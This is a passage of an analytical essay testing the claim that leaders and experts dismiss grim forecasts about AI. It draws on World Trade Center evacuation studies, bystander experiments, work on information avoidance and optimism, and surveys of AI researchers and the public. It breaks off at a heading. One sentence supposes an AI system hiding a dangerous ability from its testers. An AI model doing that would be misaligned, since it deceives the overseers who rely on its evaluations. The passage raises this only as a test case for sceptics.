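The evacuation of the World Trade Center in New York on 11 September 2001 is one of the best documented. The first plane hit the north tower at 8:46, and the second hit the south tower 16 minutes later. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later interviewed 803 survivors by telephone, chosen at random from people who held passes to the towers.

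*The World Trade Center evacuation study* (Gershon, Magda and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 1,444 people who had got out of the two towers and found an average delay of six minutes before they left. In the north tower, the median time between realising that something was wrong and leaving the floor was three minutes for survivors from floor 76 and below, and five minutes for those from floors 77 to 91, just below the impact. A few people took more than half an hour. On average, people in the north tower noticed something at 8:46, decided to leave at 8:51 and set off at 8:52, so most of the delay came before the decision.

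In NIST's survey of the north tower, only 3% carried on working before they left, while 70% talked to others, 46% gathered belongings, 30% helped someone and 23% went looking for people. One man on a floor in the 60s behaved much as normalcy bias predicts. After his fax failed to go through, he went back to the machine, feeling safe because documentaries had described the building as safe. Elia Zedeño, on the 73rd floor, told Ripley that she had wanted somebody to shout that everything was fine. A colleague instead screamed at her to get out, and even then she walked in circles looking for things to take.

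The man at the fax machine was in the minority. In Gershon's survey, 49% thought at once that the event was serious and that they would have to leave immediately, while 15% thought it was minor and did not at first consider leaving. The survey included volunteers as well as people from a random list, so these percentages may not hold for everyone in the towers.

The south tower offers a better test, because its occupants had to decide whether to leave while their own building was undamaged. Around 9:00 a loudspeaker announcement told them to return to their offices. The lowest floor that the second plane hit was the 78th. Even so, NIST estimated that about three quarters of the people above that floor had got below the impact zone before the plane struck. This estimate includes those who died. Many people had seen or heard about the fire next door, but they still had to decide that it was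 a reason to leave their own building, and most did so within 16 minutes.

Survivors who heard an announcement in the south tower were more likely to delay leaving. They may have stayed because they trusted an official message, which is a different mistake from disbelieving a warning.

If disbelief caused most of the delay, people who saw more danger should have left sooner. Gershon and colleagues found that they did. The odds of starting to leave quickly were nearly four times higher among people who judged the situation serious from the outset. But Kuligowski and Mileti (2009), in *Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers*, analysed telephone interviews with survivors and found that people who saw the event as more serious took longer to leave. This may be because, in NIST's model of the south tower, people who felt in danger were more likely to seek further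 information, which took time. The two results are hard to reconcile fully, and both depend on what survivors remembered years later, when they knew how serious the event had been.

The delays probably caused few deaths. NIST estimated that 107 people from below the impact zone died in the north tower, and 11 in the south tower. But the towers were less than half full that morning. NIST calculated that with 19,800 people in each, about 14,000 would have failed to get out. Nobody inside could have known how long the buildings would stand, so spending a few minutes collecting a bag was riskier than it felt.

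### Where the 80% figure comes from

Popular accounts often say that about 80% of people show normalcy bias in a disaster. Writers have credited the figure to io9's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias* (2013), a short article for general readers, but that article gives a figure of about 70% and doesn't attribute it to a particular study. An archived version of Wikipedia's *Normalcy bias*, from 2014 or later, gives no percentage.

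Ripley's article, one of the sources io9 lists, divides people caught in disasters into three groups. About 10% to 15% stay calm and act efficiently, 15% or fewer lose control, and the rest do very little. This last group is 70%, as io9 reports, if the other two are 15% each, and 80% if they are 10% each. The latter split matches the "10/80/10 rule" that Outdoor Life's *Your Brain on Survival* (2016) attributes to the British psychologist John Leach. Ripley also quotes Leach, who calls the largest group "stunned and bewildered".

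A reader of the website SurvivalBlog traced the numbers to Ben Sherwood's book *The Survivors Club*. In that account, Leach wanted to know why so many people died when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, and he formed his rule by examining that disaster and many others. The rule is a rule of thumb rather than a measured rate, and none of these accounts gives the number of people counted or the method used to sort them.

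The rule also concerns freezing rather than normalcy bias. In *Why people 'freeze' in an emergency* (2004), Leach attributed freezing to the limits of human thought. Under threat, a person with no practised response may be unable to form one in time. A passenger can sit motionless in a burning plane while knowing that it is on fire.

In the World Trade Center, 3% of people carried on with work, 15% thought the event was minor, and 70% talked to others first. Any of these could count as "normalcy bias", so the share of people who showed it depends on the definition. The 80% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many people would wrongly dismiss a warning, let alone how many would dismiss a forecast about AI.

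### The smoke-filled room

People judge whether something is an emergency partly by watching others. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), the American psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room. Smoke then began to enter through a small vent in the wall. The researchers watched through a one-way mirror and ended the experiment if nobody had reported the smoke within six minutes.

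| Who was in the room | Result |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students reported the smoke (75%) |
| One student with two of the researchers' assistants, who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students reported it (10%) |
| Three students who knew nothing of the plan | Someone reported it in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, someone would have reported it in about 98% of groups, because the chance of all three staying silent would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%.

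The groups were small, so one student in ten is a rough estimate, but the difference from 75% is too large to blame on chance. Students who stayed coughed, rubbed their eyes and kept writing. Afterwards they said they had taken the smoke for steam, vapour from the air conditioning, or even a gas meant to make them answer truthfully. Latané and Darley argued that each person looks to the others for signs of alarm while trying to appear calm, so everyone sees calm faces and concludes that nothing is wrong.

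This fits Suleyman's evening after the seminar. If others at the dinner were as shaken as he was, each would have wrongly assumed that the rest were not worried. A group can therefore ignore a warning that most of its members take seriously.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks. He pointed out that a fire alarm is poor evidence of fire, since most alarms are false or drills. It is useful because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has too, so nobody looks foolish by walking out.

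Yudkowsky argued that no signs of AGI's approach would make it plainly acceptable to act, because people would always be able to dispute the signs. He also did not expect experts to agree that AGI was close until very late. He recalled that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and that the brothers flew in 1903. This example shows that people close to a technology can badly underestimate how near it is, but he chose it for that purpose, and inventors have also promised machines that took decades longer than they said.

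A more serious problem with the waiting-room comparison is that the danger from AI is in dispute, whereas Latané and Darley knew there was smoke and knew what students did about it when alone. Silence in a meeting about AI may mean that people are hiding their worry or that they have none. Anonymous surveys can help separate the two. Yudkowsky's explanation would gain support if researchers or executives gave much higher estimates of the danger in private than they would defend in front of colleagues. If the estimates matched, their calm would more likely reflect what they believe.

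### Choosing not to know

People can also avoid a warning by never looking at it. In *Information Avoidance* (2017), the economists Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein reviewed research on people who turn down free information that they know is available. Some physically avoid it, as when a patient leaves a test result unopened. Others receive it but ignore it or interpret it in a way that suits them.

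Normalcy bias and information avoidance are nearly opposite states of mind, since the man at the fax machine thought he was safe and the patient with the unopened envelope suspects bad news. Suleyman's phrase about looking away from dark realities fits the patient much better. Many people who have a parent with Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disease, choose not to take the genetic test that would tell them whether they will develop it, although they know they are at risk.

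Golman and colleagues also describe avoidance that has little to do with unpleasant feelings. A person may avoid learning how a purchase harms others to keep buying with a clear conscience, or may stay ignorant because knowledge would weaken their position in a negotiation. An AI company might likewise decline to test a system for dangerous abilities because a bad result would oblige it to delay a release. To call this fear-based pessimism aversion, a critic would need some evidence that managers avoided the result even when the knowledge could not hurt the company.

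The best-known measurements of avoidance come from studies of investors. Dan Galai and Orly Sade introduced the term "ostrich effect" in 2006, after finding that Israeli savers accepted lower returns on bank deposits than on government treasury bills with similar risk. Because savers could sell the bills at any time, they would normally accept a lower return on the bills than on deposits. Galai and Sade suggested that savers accepted the lower return on deposits to avoid seeing daily price changes.

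Niklas Karlsson, George Loewenstein and Duane Seppi tested the idea more directly in *The Ostrich Effect* (2009), using records of how often Scandinavian and American investors looked up their accounts. Investors looked more often when markets were rising than when they were flat or falling. In *Financial Attention* (2016), Nachum Sicherman and colleagues found that daily logins to American retirement accounts fell by 9.5% after the market declined.

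A drop of 9.5% means that more than 90% of the usual logins still happened. Avoidance can also be sensible, since a saver who will not retire for twenty years has little use for news of a single day's losses and might sell in alarm on seeing them. In *The Meerkat Effect* (2014), however, Svetlana Gherzi and colleagues found that 617 British investors checked their portfolios more after both rises and falls. They compared these investors to meerkats, which stand up to watch for danger.

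Investors are a useful comparison for people following AI because they receive repeated news about something they care about and can choose whether to look. But an account balance is an undisputed fact, while a grim forecast about AI is an argument that a reader may skip because it seems weak. A closer test would offer people a choice between two articles on AI by equally respected authors, one described as reassuring and the other as alarming, and record which they open. People might well choose the alarming one out of curiosity.

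### Officials who expect panic

Officials who accept a warning may still hold it back because they think the public will panic. Disaster researchers have found that this fear affected official warnings during a flood on the Rio Grande in Mexico, during the flooding of Florence and after a volcanic eruption in Japan. In a milder case, an aviation researcher who believed that better safety briefings would save lives complained to Ripley that airline representatives had repeatedly told him they did not want to scare passengers.

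The fear of panic is mostly misplaced. In Gershon's survey of World Trade Center evacuees, 96% said that they had acted calmly as they left. People may flatter themselves when describing their own behavior, but survivors interviewed by NIST also described others walking down steadily and letting injured people pass. Ripley also reports that people in disasters panic only under certain rare conditions.

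Withholding information can itself do harm. In *To Prevent 'Panic' in an Underground Emergency* (1991), the fire researchers Guylène Proulx and Jonathan Sime report evacuating an underground station in Newcastle several times, giving passengers different information each time. When only an alarm bell rang, many people waited to find out what it meant. Passengers left much sooner when loudspeakers told them what was happening and where to go.

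In *Elites and Panic* (2008), the sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued that people in authority are quick to expect the public to panic, and can also cause panic and panic themselves. They relied on examples and did not measure how often any of this happens, so their paper cannot show that elites are more fearful than other people.

Their argument suggests another reading of Suleyman's complaint. A minister who privately believes a grim forecast about AI, but calls it far-fetched on television to keep people calm, is playing down a negative account of the future. That fits Suleyman's glossary definition, even though the minister has accepted the forecast. The minister's calm may then mislead everyone else, as the assistants' calm did in the smoke-filled room. Private papers or quiet government precautions could distinguish such a minister from one who could not bear to think about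 the subject.

### When it is reasonable to expect more of the same

People in the towers who doubted that anything was wrong could look out of a window, and most found out within minutes that they had to leave. A forecast that people will lose control of AI is about something that has never happened. There may be no agreed sign of it to look for, and someone who consults four experts may get four different answers. Checking with others delayed people in New York by minutes, but with AI it could go on for years in good faith.

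Expecting continuity is often correct. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for how far a quiet record should reassure someone who knows nothing else about a risk. If an event has not happened in *n* comparable periods, the chance that it happens in the next one is:

1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

If a town has gone 98 years without a serious flood, its residents should put the chance of one next year at 1 in 100, and they can sensibly expect to stay dry that year. The same reasoning puts the chance of a flood over the next thirty years at about 23%, which is too high to justify building a hospital beside the river.

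The rule also depends on the periods being comparable. If developers pave over the hills upstream, the old flood record becomes much less useful. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Normalcy bias*, applies a related argument to the risk of human extinction. People used to small hazards treat them as the upper limit of what can happen, and once defences stop the minor floods, they build on the flood plain, where a major one can reach them. If the danger of AI grows with capability, mild accidents with today's systems would similarly be weak evidence about much more capable ones. The lack of a human extinction so far is even weaker evidence, because nobody would be alive to observe any other record. People would survive to observe smaller disasters, so each year of widespread AI use without one is some reassurance.

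Even if a disaster is unlikely, people may have reason to take precautions, as they do when they buy insurance. Some precautions against AI risk, such as testing a system before release, require little sacrifice. Halting development would require far more, so it is justified only if disaster is more likely or would be worse.

Expecting continuity becomes a bias when people still expect it after their reasons for doing so have gone. Sceptics could say in advance what would worry them, such as an AI system hiding a dangerous ability from its testers, and others could see whether the sceptics changed their minds if it happened. A sceptic who then called that behaviour unimportant, without new information that explained it away, would look much more biased, like the man at the fax machine.

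Researchers could also study how people check a warning. According to io9, people in emergencies keep asking around until somebody tells them everything is fine. An experiment could give participants an alarming forecast about AI and let them consult as many experts as they liked, with the experts' answers in random order. Participants who stopped at the first reassuring answer, but kept asking after an equally well-argued alarming one, would show a bias whether or not the forecast was true.

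## Whether leaders and experts are more dismissive than others

Suleyman thinks secure and powerful people are the most likely to dismiss a grim forecast. If he is right, either power makes people more hopeful or hopeful people are more likely to gain power. These explanations would call for different remedies. If power makes people more hopeful, a worried scientist who joins a company's board might gradually stop worrying. If boards mostly attract optimists, the scientist would stay worried, and recruiting more such people could give the company a more sober view of danger.

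### Power and the people who get it

*Power, Optimism, and Risk-taking* (2006), by the psychologists Cameron Anderson and Adam Galinsky, reports five studies of how feeling powerful affects people's view of risk. People who generally felt powerful judged risks more optimistically. That could be only because cheerful people feel powerful, so Anderson and Galinsky also ran experiments that made some participants feel powerful. Those participants were also more optimistic about risks, and more willing to take them. But they felt powerful for only a few minutes in a laboratory, so the results may not apply to people who have run a company for years.

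Researchers have had trouble repeating some related experiments. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that people who briefly held an expansive posture felt more powerful and gambled more readily. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the test with 200 people in 2015. Those who held the expansive posture again said they felt more powerful, but they took no more risks than the other participants. Anderson and Galinsky did not use postures, so this result doesn't refute their findings, but it is a reason for caution about small experiments on power.

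Security may even work against the effect Suleyman describes. In experiments published in 2011, Jennifer Jordan, Niro Sivanathan and Galinsky found that people with unstable power took more risks than people with secure power. Taking risks is different from dismissing warnings, but the result does not support the idea that security adds to the effect of power.

The evidence that founders are optimists is stronger. In a study published in 1988, Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. Of these owners, 81% put their own chance of success at seven in ten or better, but only 39% gave such odds to other businesses like theirs. A full 33% were certain they would succeed. Poorly prepared owners were just as confident as well-prepared ones.

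Most of these owners ran small firms, and they answered after they had already committed themselves, when doubt would have been painful. Finding out whether the optimism or the role comes first requires following people over time, as Christopher Dawson and colleagues did with British survey data in *Entrepreneurship: Cause or Consequence of Financial Optimism?* (2014). Employees who would later become self-employed already overestimated their future finances by more than employees who never did, and the overestimate grew once they were self-employed. So optimists chose self-employment, which then seems to have made them more optimistic. Many self-employed people have no power over anyone, however, so the second effect may come from working for oneself.

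John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Manju Puri reported in 2013 that chief executives also scored considerably higher for optimism on personality tests than the general population. They tested people who already had the job, so they could not tell whether the job had made them optimistic. In 2008, Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor had used a mathematical model to show how selection alone might explain such optimism. A manager who underestimates risk chooses riskier projects, and a company that promotes whoever gets the best results will often promote that manager.

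Suppose, for example, that ten cautious managers each earn a return of 5%, while ten bold ones each have an even chance of earning 15% or losing 5%. Both groups earn 5% on average, but a bold manager will have the best result unless all ten bold managers lose money, and the chance of that is 1 in 1,024. A company that promotes whoever has the best result would therefore nearly always promote a bold manager.

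Overconfident executives do act differently. In a 2008 paper, Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate classed executives as overconfident if they habitually kept options to buy their own company's shares long after they could have cashed them in at a profit. The odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher for these executives than for others. Another form of overconfidence is being too sure of one's forecasts, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic. Itzhak Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked American finance chiefs for a range that they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return. The actual return fell inside the range only 36% of the time. A leader who is overconfident in this way might be far too sure either that AI is safe or that it is unsafe.

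Nearly all of this research concerns people's own prospects or their own companies. The owners Cooper studied were much less hopeful about similar businesses than about their own, so they recognized the risks of their trade. The head of an AI laboratory could similarly believe that AI is very dangerous but that their own laboratory will handle it well. That confidence in the laboratory may be optimism bias, but the person still accepts that AI is very dangerous.

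### When a warning threatens an identity

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale University, argues that some people play down risks for a different reason, which he calls identity-protective cognition: they resist information that threatens their group's standing. Earlier researchers had noticed that white American men worried less about many hazards than women and minorities did. In 2007 Kahan and colleagues reported a survey of about 1,800 Americans in which the difference came largely from white men who valued hierarchy and individual freedom. In their interpretation, these men were defending activities, such as commerce and gun ownership, on which their status depended.

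An AI researcher could be in the same position. Someone who has spent twenty years building a technology, and whose friends all build it too, has more to lose from a warning about it than a nurse or a bus driver does. This would explain why technologists in particular might reject forecasts about AI, even if they aren't optimistic about anything else.

Being well informed may not make people less dismissive of a risk. In a 2012 study of 1,540 American adults, Kahan and colleagues compared views on climate change with scores on tests of scientific knowledge and numeracy. The gap between people with opposing cultural values was widest among those with the highest scores, who should have agreed more if ignorance were the reason people dismissed the risk. High scorers may be better at finding arguments for what their group already believes. That would also apply to people whose group expects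 a catastrophe, so the study does not show that powerful or optimistic people are especially prone to this kind of reasoning.

One result about AI experts resembles Kahan's. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center report, 63% of the male experts surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 36% of the female experts. Women in the field may identify with it less, or they may have seen more of its faults. In another survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), 8% of women and 4% of men named bias in AI systems as their greatest worry.

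### What researchers say about extinction

Most of what is known about expert opinion on AI comes from researchers, because they are much easier to survey than chief executives. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. All had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

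Each researcher answered one of three versions of a question about extinction. The simplest asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. The median answer was 5%, and 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. In the version limited to the next hundred years, 41% gave at least 10%. The third version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and 51% gave at least 10%. This outcome is a special case of the one in the simplest version, so it can't be more probable. A larger share of respondents still gave it at least 10%, which suggests that these estimates are rough.

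Even if rough, these estimates are hard to reconcile with blanket denial. Grace and colleagues also asked about the long-run effect of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. About 70% of all respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks of AI.

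Many AI researchers are dismissive of other people's fears. When Grace and colleagues asked to what extent concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". In the same survey, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If both figures hold for the whole group, at least 13% of the researchers held both views. Someone who heard one of them dismiss a question about AI risk could easily conclude that the researcher saw no danger.

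Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to how likely researchers thought an extremely bad outcome was. If status made researchers more dismissive, senior ones should have given lower estimates. The finding is only weak evidence against Suleyman's claim, since a senior researcher may have far less power than the chief executive of a small company.

Critics have raised two objections to the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connected it with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to human existence. The concern is that both the organisers and the respondents were worried about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues objected to asking for probabilities at all, because this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are.

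In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, Grace responds to the objection that people worried about AI risk were more likely to take part. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 15% of the people contacted took part. Among those who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%, and these respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise the alarm.

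This is a good defence of the sample, but it raises a doubt about the number. A person who has barely thought about human extinction and writes "5%" may mean only that it is unlikely but can't be ruled out. Grace herself says that such forecasts are not very reliable. Still, thousands of researchers gave an answer above zero, and that is enough for the survey to serve as evidence about denial.

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London have published the newest large survey of AI researchers, though they collected the answers in June and July 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses from people who had posted AI papers online. When asked to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, only 3% named an existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers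 concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share naming an existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry.

The 3% and the 5% don't contradict each other. Someone who sees a one-in-twenty chance that AI will end humanity, perhaps late in the century, can still worry more about faked videos at the next election. The team also sorted related answers into separate categories, including alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), safety (2%) and disempowerment (1%). Together with the existential answers, these make up at most about 12%. Most of these researchers were therefore thinking about other things, but concern about how people would misuse AI is still concern about AI, and some of these worries are on Suleyman's own list.

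A more recent study had similar results. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three of 24 kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, followed by 23.5% for concentration of power. The question covered just five years, so experts who expect a catastrophe later had less reason to choose risks that could lead to one.

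AI has improved greatly since 2023 and 2024, and researchers may answer differently now. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in November 2026 the paper *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 results to compare AI systems' estimates with those of human researchers.

### Experts compared with the public

Several surveys have asked AI experts and the public similar questions, and in all of them the experts viewed AI more favourably. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* draws on a survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and a survey of 1,013 experts living in the United States the same year. eWeek reported that 47% of the experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited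 was 15% among the experts and 51% among the public.

Experts were also less pessimistic than the public about jobs, the subject of Suleyman's fullest warning in the boardroom. McClain and colleagues found that 64% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. Even so, a substantial minority of experts were willing to say that their own technology would leave fewer jobs.

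The public has not become more optimistic since. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. About 40% expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years and 16% expected it to do good, while 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. There was no new survey of experts to compare with these figures.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) found the same gap in 2025 surveys of 76 people who work on AI and 212 who do not, most of them in Europe. About 33% of the practitioners and 10% of the public took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. The researchers recruited participants through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for either group as a whole.

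Comparing how groups rate specific dangers is more useful than asking about their general mood. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey in which about 120 AI researchers and 400 registered American voters rated 18 risks. These included monopolies, loss of privacy, terrorist attacks, the collapse of civilisation and human extinction. Participants used one slider to rate how likely each risk was in the next decade or two, and another to rate how much damage it would do, from negligible to catastrophic.

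Voters thought the risks were more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and the two groups differed about twice as much on damage as on likelihood. Voters were also more eager to slow AI down. But the groups broadly agreed on how the risks compared. Both thought disasters such as the collapse of civilisation were much less likely than economic or ethical harms, and much worse if they happened.

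The experts in this survey were less likely than the voters to want technology companies to be mainly responsible for managing the risks (about 15% compared with about 26%). More than half of each group preferred international bodies.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison. It surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic experts, most of them also in Germany. Each participant saw 15 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, chosen at random from a set of 71. They rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

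On average, the experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. On a scale from −100 to +100, they rated the risk at 19 and the benefit at 15, while the public rated them at 35 and −5. The experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging whether AI was good or bad. Perceived benefit had about three times as much influence as perceived risk on their judgements, compared with about twice as much among the public.

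This sounds like the attitude Suleyman complains of, but the ratings of individual statements fit it less well. In this table, a positive number means people leaned towards "will happen" or "good", and a negative number means they leaned towards "will not happen" or "bad".

| In ten years, AI … | Will it happen? Experts | Will it happen? Public | Good or bad? Experts | Good or bad? Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
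| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | −51 | −46 |
| divides society | +44 | +42 | −78 | −40 |
| supervises our private life | +61 | +56 | −67 | −51 |
| destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 | +3 | −34 |

The experts thought it much less likely than the public did that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control. They were slightly more inclined to expect it to divide society and monitor people's private lives, and they rated these outcomes more negatively. (The paper's text describes the public as more negative about AI destroying humanity and dividing society, but the published ratings show the opposite.) People who avoided pessimistic thoughts about AI would be unlikely to give such answers.

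The statement about jobs is the most relevant to Suleyman's boardroom. The experts were more convinced than the public that AI would destroy many jobs, and on average they saw this as neither good nor bad. Perhaps they expected new work to replace the old, or thought their own jobs were safe. A member of the public who heard such an expert talk calmly about unemployment might suspect denial, even though the expert accepted the forecast and minded it less than the public did. Only about 25 experts saw each statement, so the individual numbers are imprecise.

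AI scientists in one survey were more likely than the public to be simply positive about AI, but also more likely to hold the uncomfortable view that it is both very promising and very dangerous. O'Donovan and colleagues describe the survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, who sorted people by how much risk and how much benefit they saw in AI. The largest group of scientists, 41%, saw a great deal of both, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4% of the public.

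### Why the gap does not show who is biased

Gruetzemacher and colleagues considered whether the experts in their study were complacent or the voters were alarmist, and called the matter "indeterminate". That is the right conclusion from their data, because nobody knows the true risks, so neither group's views can be checked against them.

Experts may worry less than other people because they know more about AI. A researcher who has spent months trying to make an AI system do something simple may have good reason to doubt that it will soon take over the world. But someone can be an expert in building AI without being an expert in its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about AI safety research. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things,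 such as resources or their own survival, as means to those goals. The experts who worried least tended to know least about such ideas. They may have avoided the subject because it was unpleasant, or looked at it briefly and found it unconvincing.

Managers may also be more confident than researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues cite the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who argued that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step away, because they see its problems every day. A chief executive who relies on engineers' summaries would then be more certain than the engineers themselves. This could explain the calm that Suleyman saw in the boardroom even if nobody there was afraid.

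Self-interest is another possible cause, but the evidence is mixed. Loakman and Lin asked whether companies should be free to train AI on public material without the explicit consent of the copyright holders. About 31% of practitioners said yes, compared with 4% of the public. Practitioners benefit from easy access to data, as Loakman and Lin point out, while some members of the public own the material. But if money shaped opinions strongly, researchers in companies should think quite differently from those in universities. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 43% of industry researchers and 47% of academics wanted companies to get explicit permission before using people's work. Industry researchers were more likely than academics to say that the public worries too much about AI, but about as likely to name existential risk as their main worry.

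Academic researchers also have a stake in AI, since their grants, students and reputations depend on it. A better comparison would be with people who understand the technology but gain nothing from it, though they are hard to find.

Survey results also depend on who becomes an expert and who agrees to answer. People who think AI is useless or immoral rarely write a doctoral thesis on how to improve it, so enthusiasts will be more common at a machine learning conference than among the general public. This selection would make experts more positive on average even if working on AI never changed anyone's mind. The same process seems to bring optimists into business.

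Who chooses to answer can matter just as much. Organisers of a public discussion at Harvard University asked the audience a lightly adapted version of the AI Impacts extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer before the event of between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The two groups answered more than two years apart and the wording differed slightly, but much of the difference probably comes from who chose to attend. Gruetzemacher's team emailed 8,000 researchers, offering each a $50 gift card, and received only 118 completed surveys (1.5%), so it is unknown whether the researchers who didn't respond were more or less worried.

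The response rate can also depend on who is counted. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people to take the University College London survey and give its response rate as 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 who began the questionnaire. AI Impacts gives the rate as 4%, which matches the 4,260 people whose answers O'Donovan's team used.

Differences in the questions can also create a gap. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and compared this with 57% of the British public in a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey. Another 9% of researchers and 28% of the public thought the risks were greater, which leaves 4% and 15% who expressed neither view. If those people are excluded, the figures are 91% and 67%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 24. This still compares researchers in 92 countries with residents of Britain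 alone.

The same two surveys also show that the difference between researchers and the public depends on whether they are thinking about benefits or harms. Over a third of the British public (36%) did not believe AI could improve people's lives, a view shared by fewer than 1% of researchers. But when choosing from a list of possible harms, both groups had the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

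### The people Suleyman had in mind

Most of the experts in these surveys are not the leaders whom Suleyman accuses. Those in Gruetzemacher's survey were 32 on average, and about three quarters of those in O'Donovan's worked in universities or research organisations. Few of them could decide whether a company releases a new system or a government regulates it, and there is little evidence about people who can.

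At a Yale University summit in June 2023, 119 chief executives answered a poll on whether AI could destroy humanity. According to CNN, 34% said it could do so within ten years, another 8% said within five, and the other 58% said it could never happen and that they were not worried. Most of them led companies that use AI, such as retailers and manufacturers, and the question was about what is possible, so their answers can't be compared directly with a probability of 5%. Still, more than four in ten accepted an extreme forecast, which is a very different response from the one Suleyman remembers. The majority dismissed the risk at least as completely as anyone he heard.

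Other polls of elites have dealt mainly with benefits. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites surveys in which academics, policymakers and executives were hopeful about health care, education, research and profits. Its own survey covered local American officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. These officials were hopeful about innovation but also expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and most supported government oversight of AI. Many said they did not know enough to make decisions about it, which may well lead to inaction but is different from refusing to listen.

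*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) compared the views of 330 Americans with those of 100 people whom Time magazine had named as influential in AI. The public feared AI getting out of control, while the influential people talked more about regulation. Time's list includes well-known critics of the industry as well as its executives, so the group's average is weak evidence of what executives think. Famous people also speak with an audience in mind and may say something else in private.

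No published survey appears to have asked for confidential responses to the same grim forecast from both ordinary people and the founders and heads of AI companies, government ministers or national legislators. Nor does anyone seem to have measured pessimism aversion among the professors who run university seminars on technology risk, like the one where Suleyman watched people squirm. The claim that elites are especially averse to pessimism therefore remains untested for almost all the people it is about.

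The existing surveys also record what people believe at one moment, whereas pessimism aversion is a way of reacting to a warning. The survey of 111 experts came closest to measuring a reaction, because participants received arguments about AI safety and reported whether these changed their views. But it had no comparison group from outside the field, so its results cannot establish whether experts who kept their views were more dismissive than other people would have been.

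## What technologists and policymakers have said and done since 2023

Few leaders answer confidential surveys, but they often talk about AI in public. If they dismiss grim forecasts instinctively, as Suleyman says, we would expect them to give no testable reasons and to keep dismissing the forecasts whatever happens. A leader who gives a testable reason and reconsiders when it proves wrong is not showing pessimism aversion.

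Public statements are imperfect evidence. Journalists report striking remarks by famous people, so counting those remarks cannot establish how common an attitude is. A vice president or chief executive also speaks with voters, investors or customers in mind, and may privately believe something different. But a few clear exceptions are enough to refute the claim that leaders never face the danger, and dated statements can show whether a leader's reasons have changed.

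### Four dismissals

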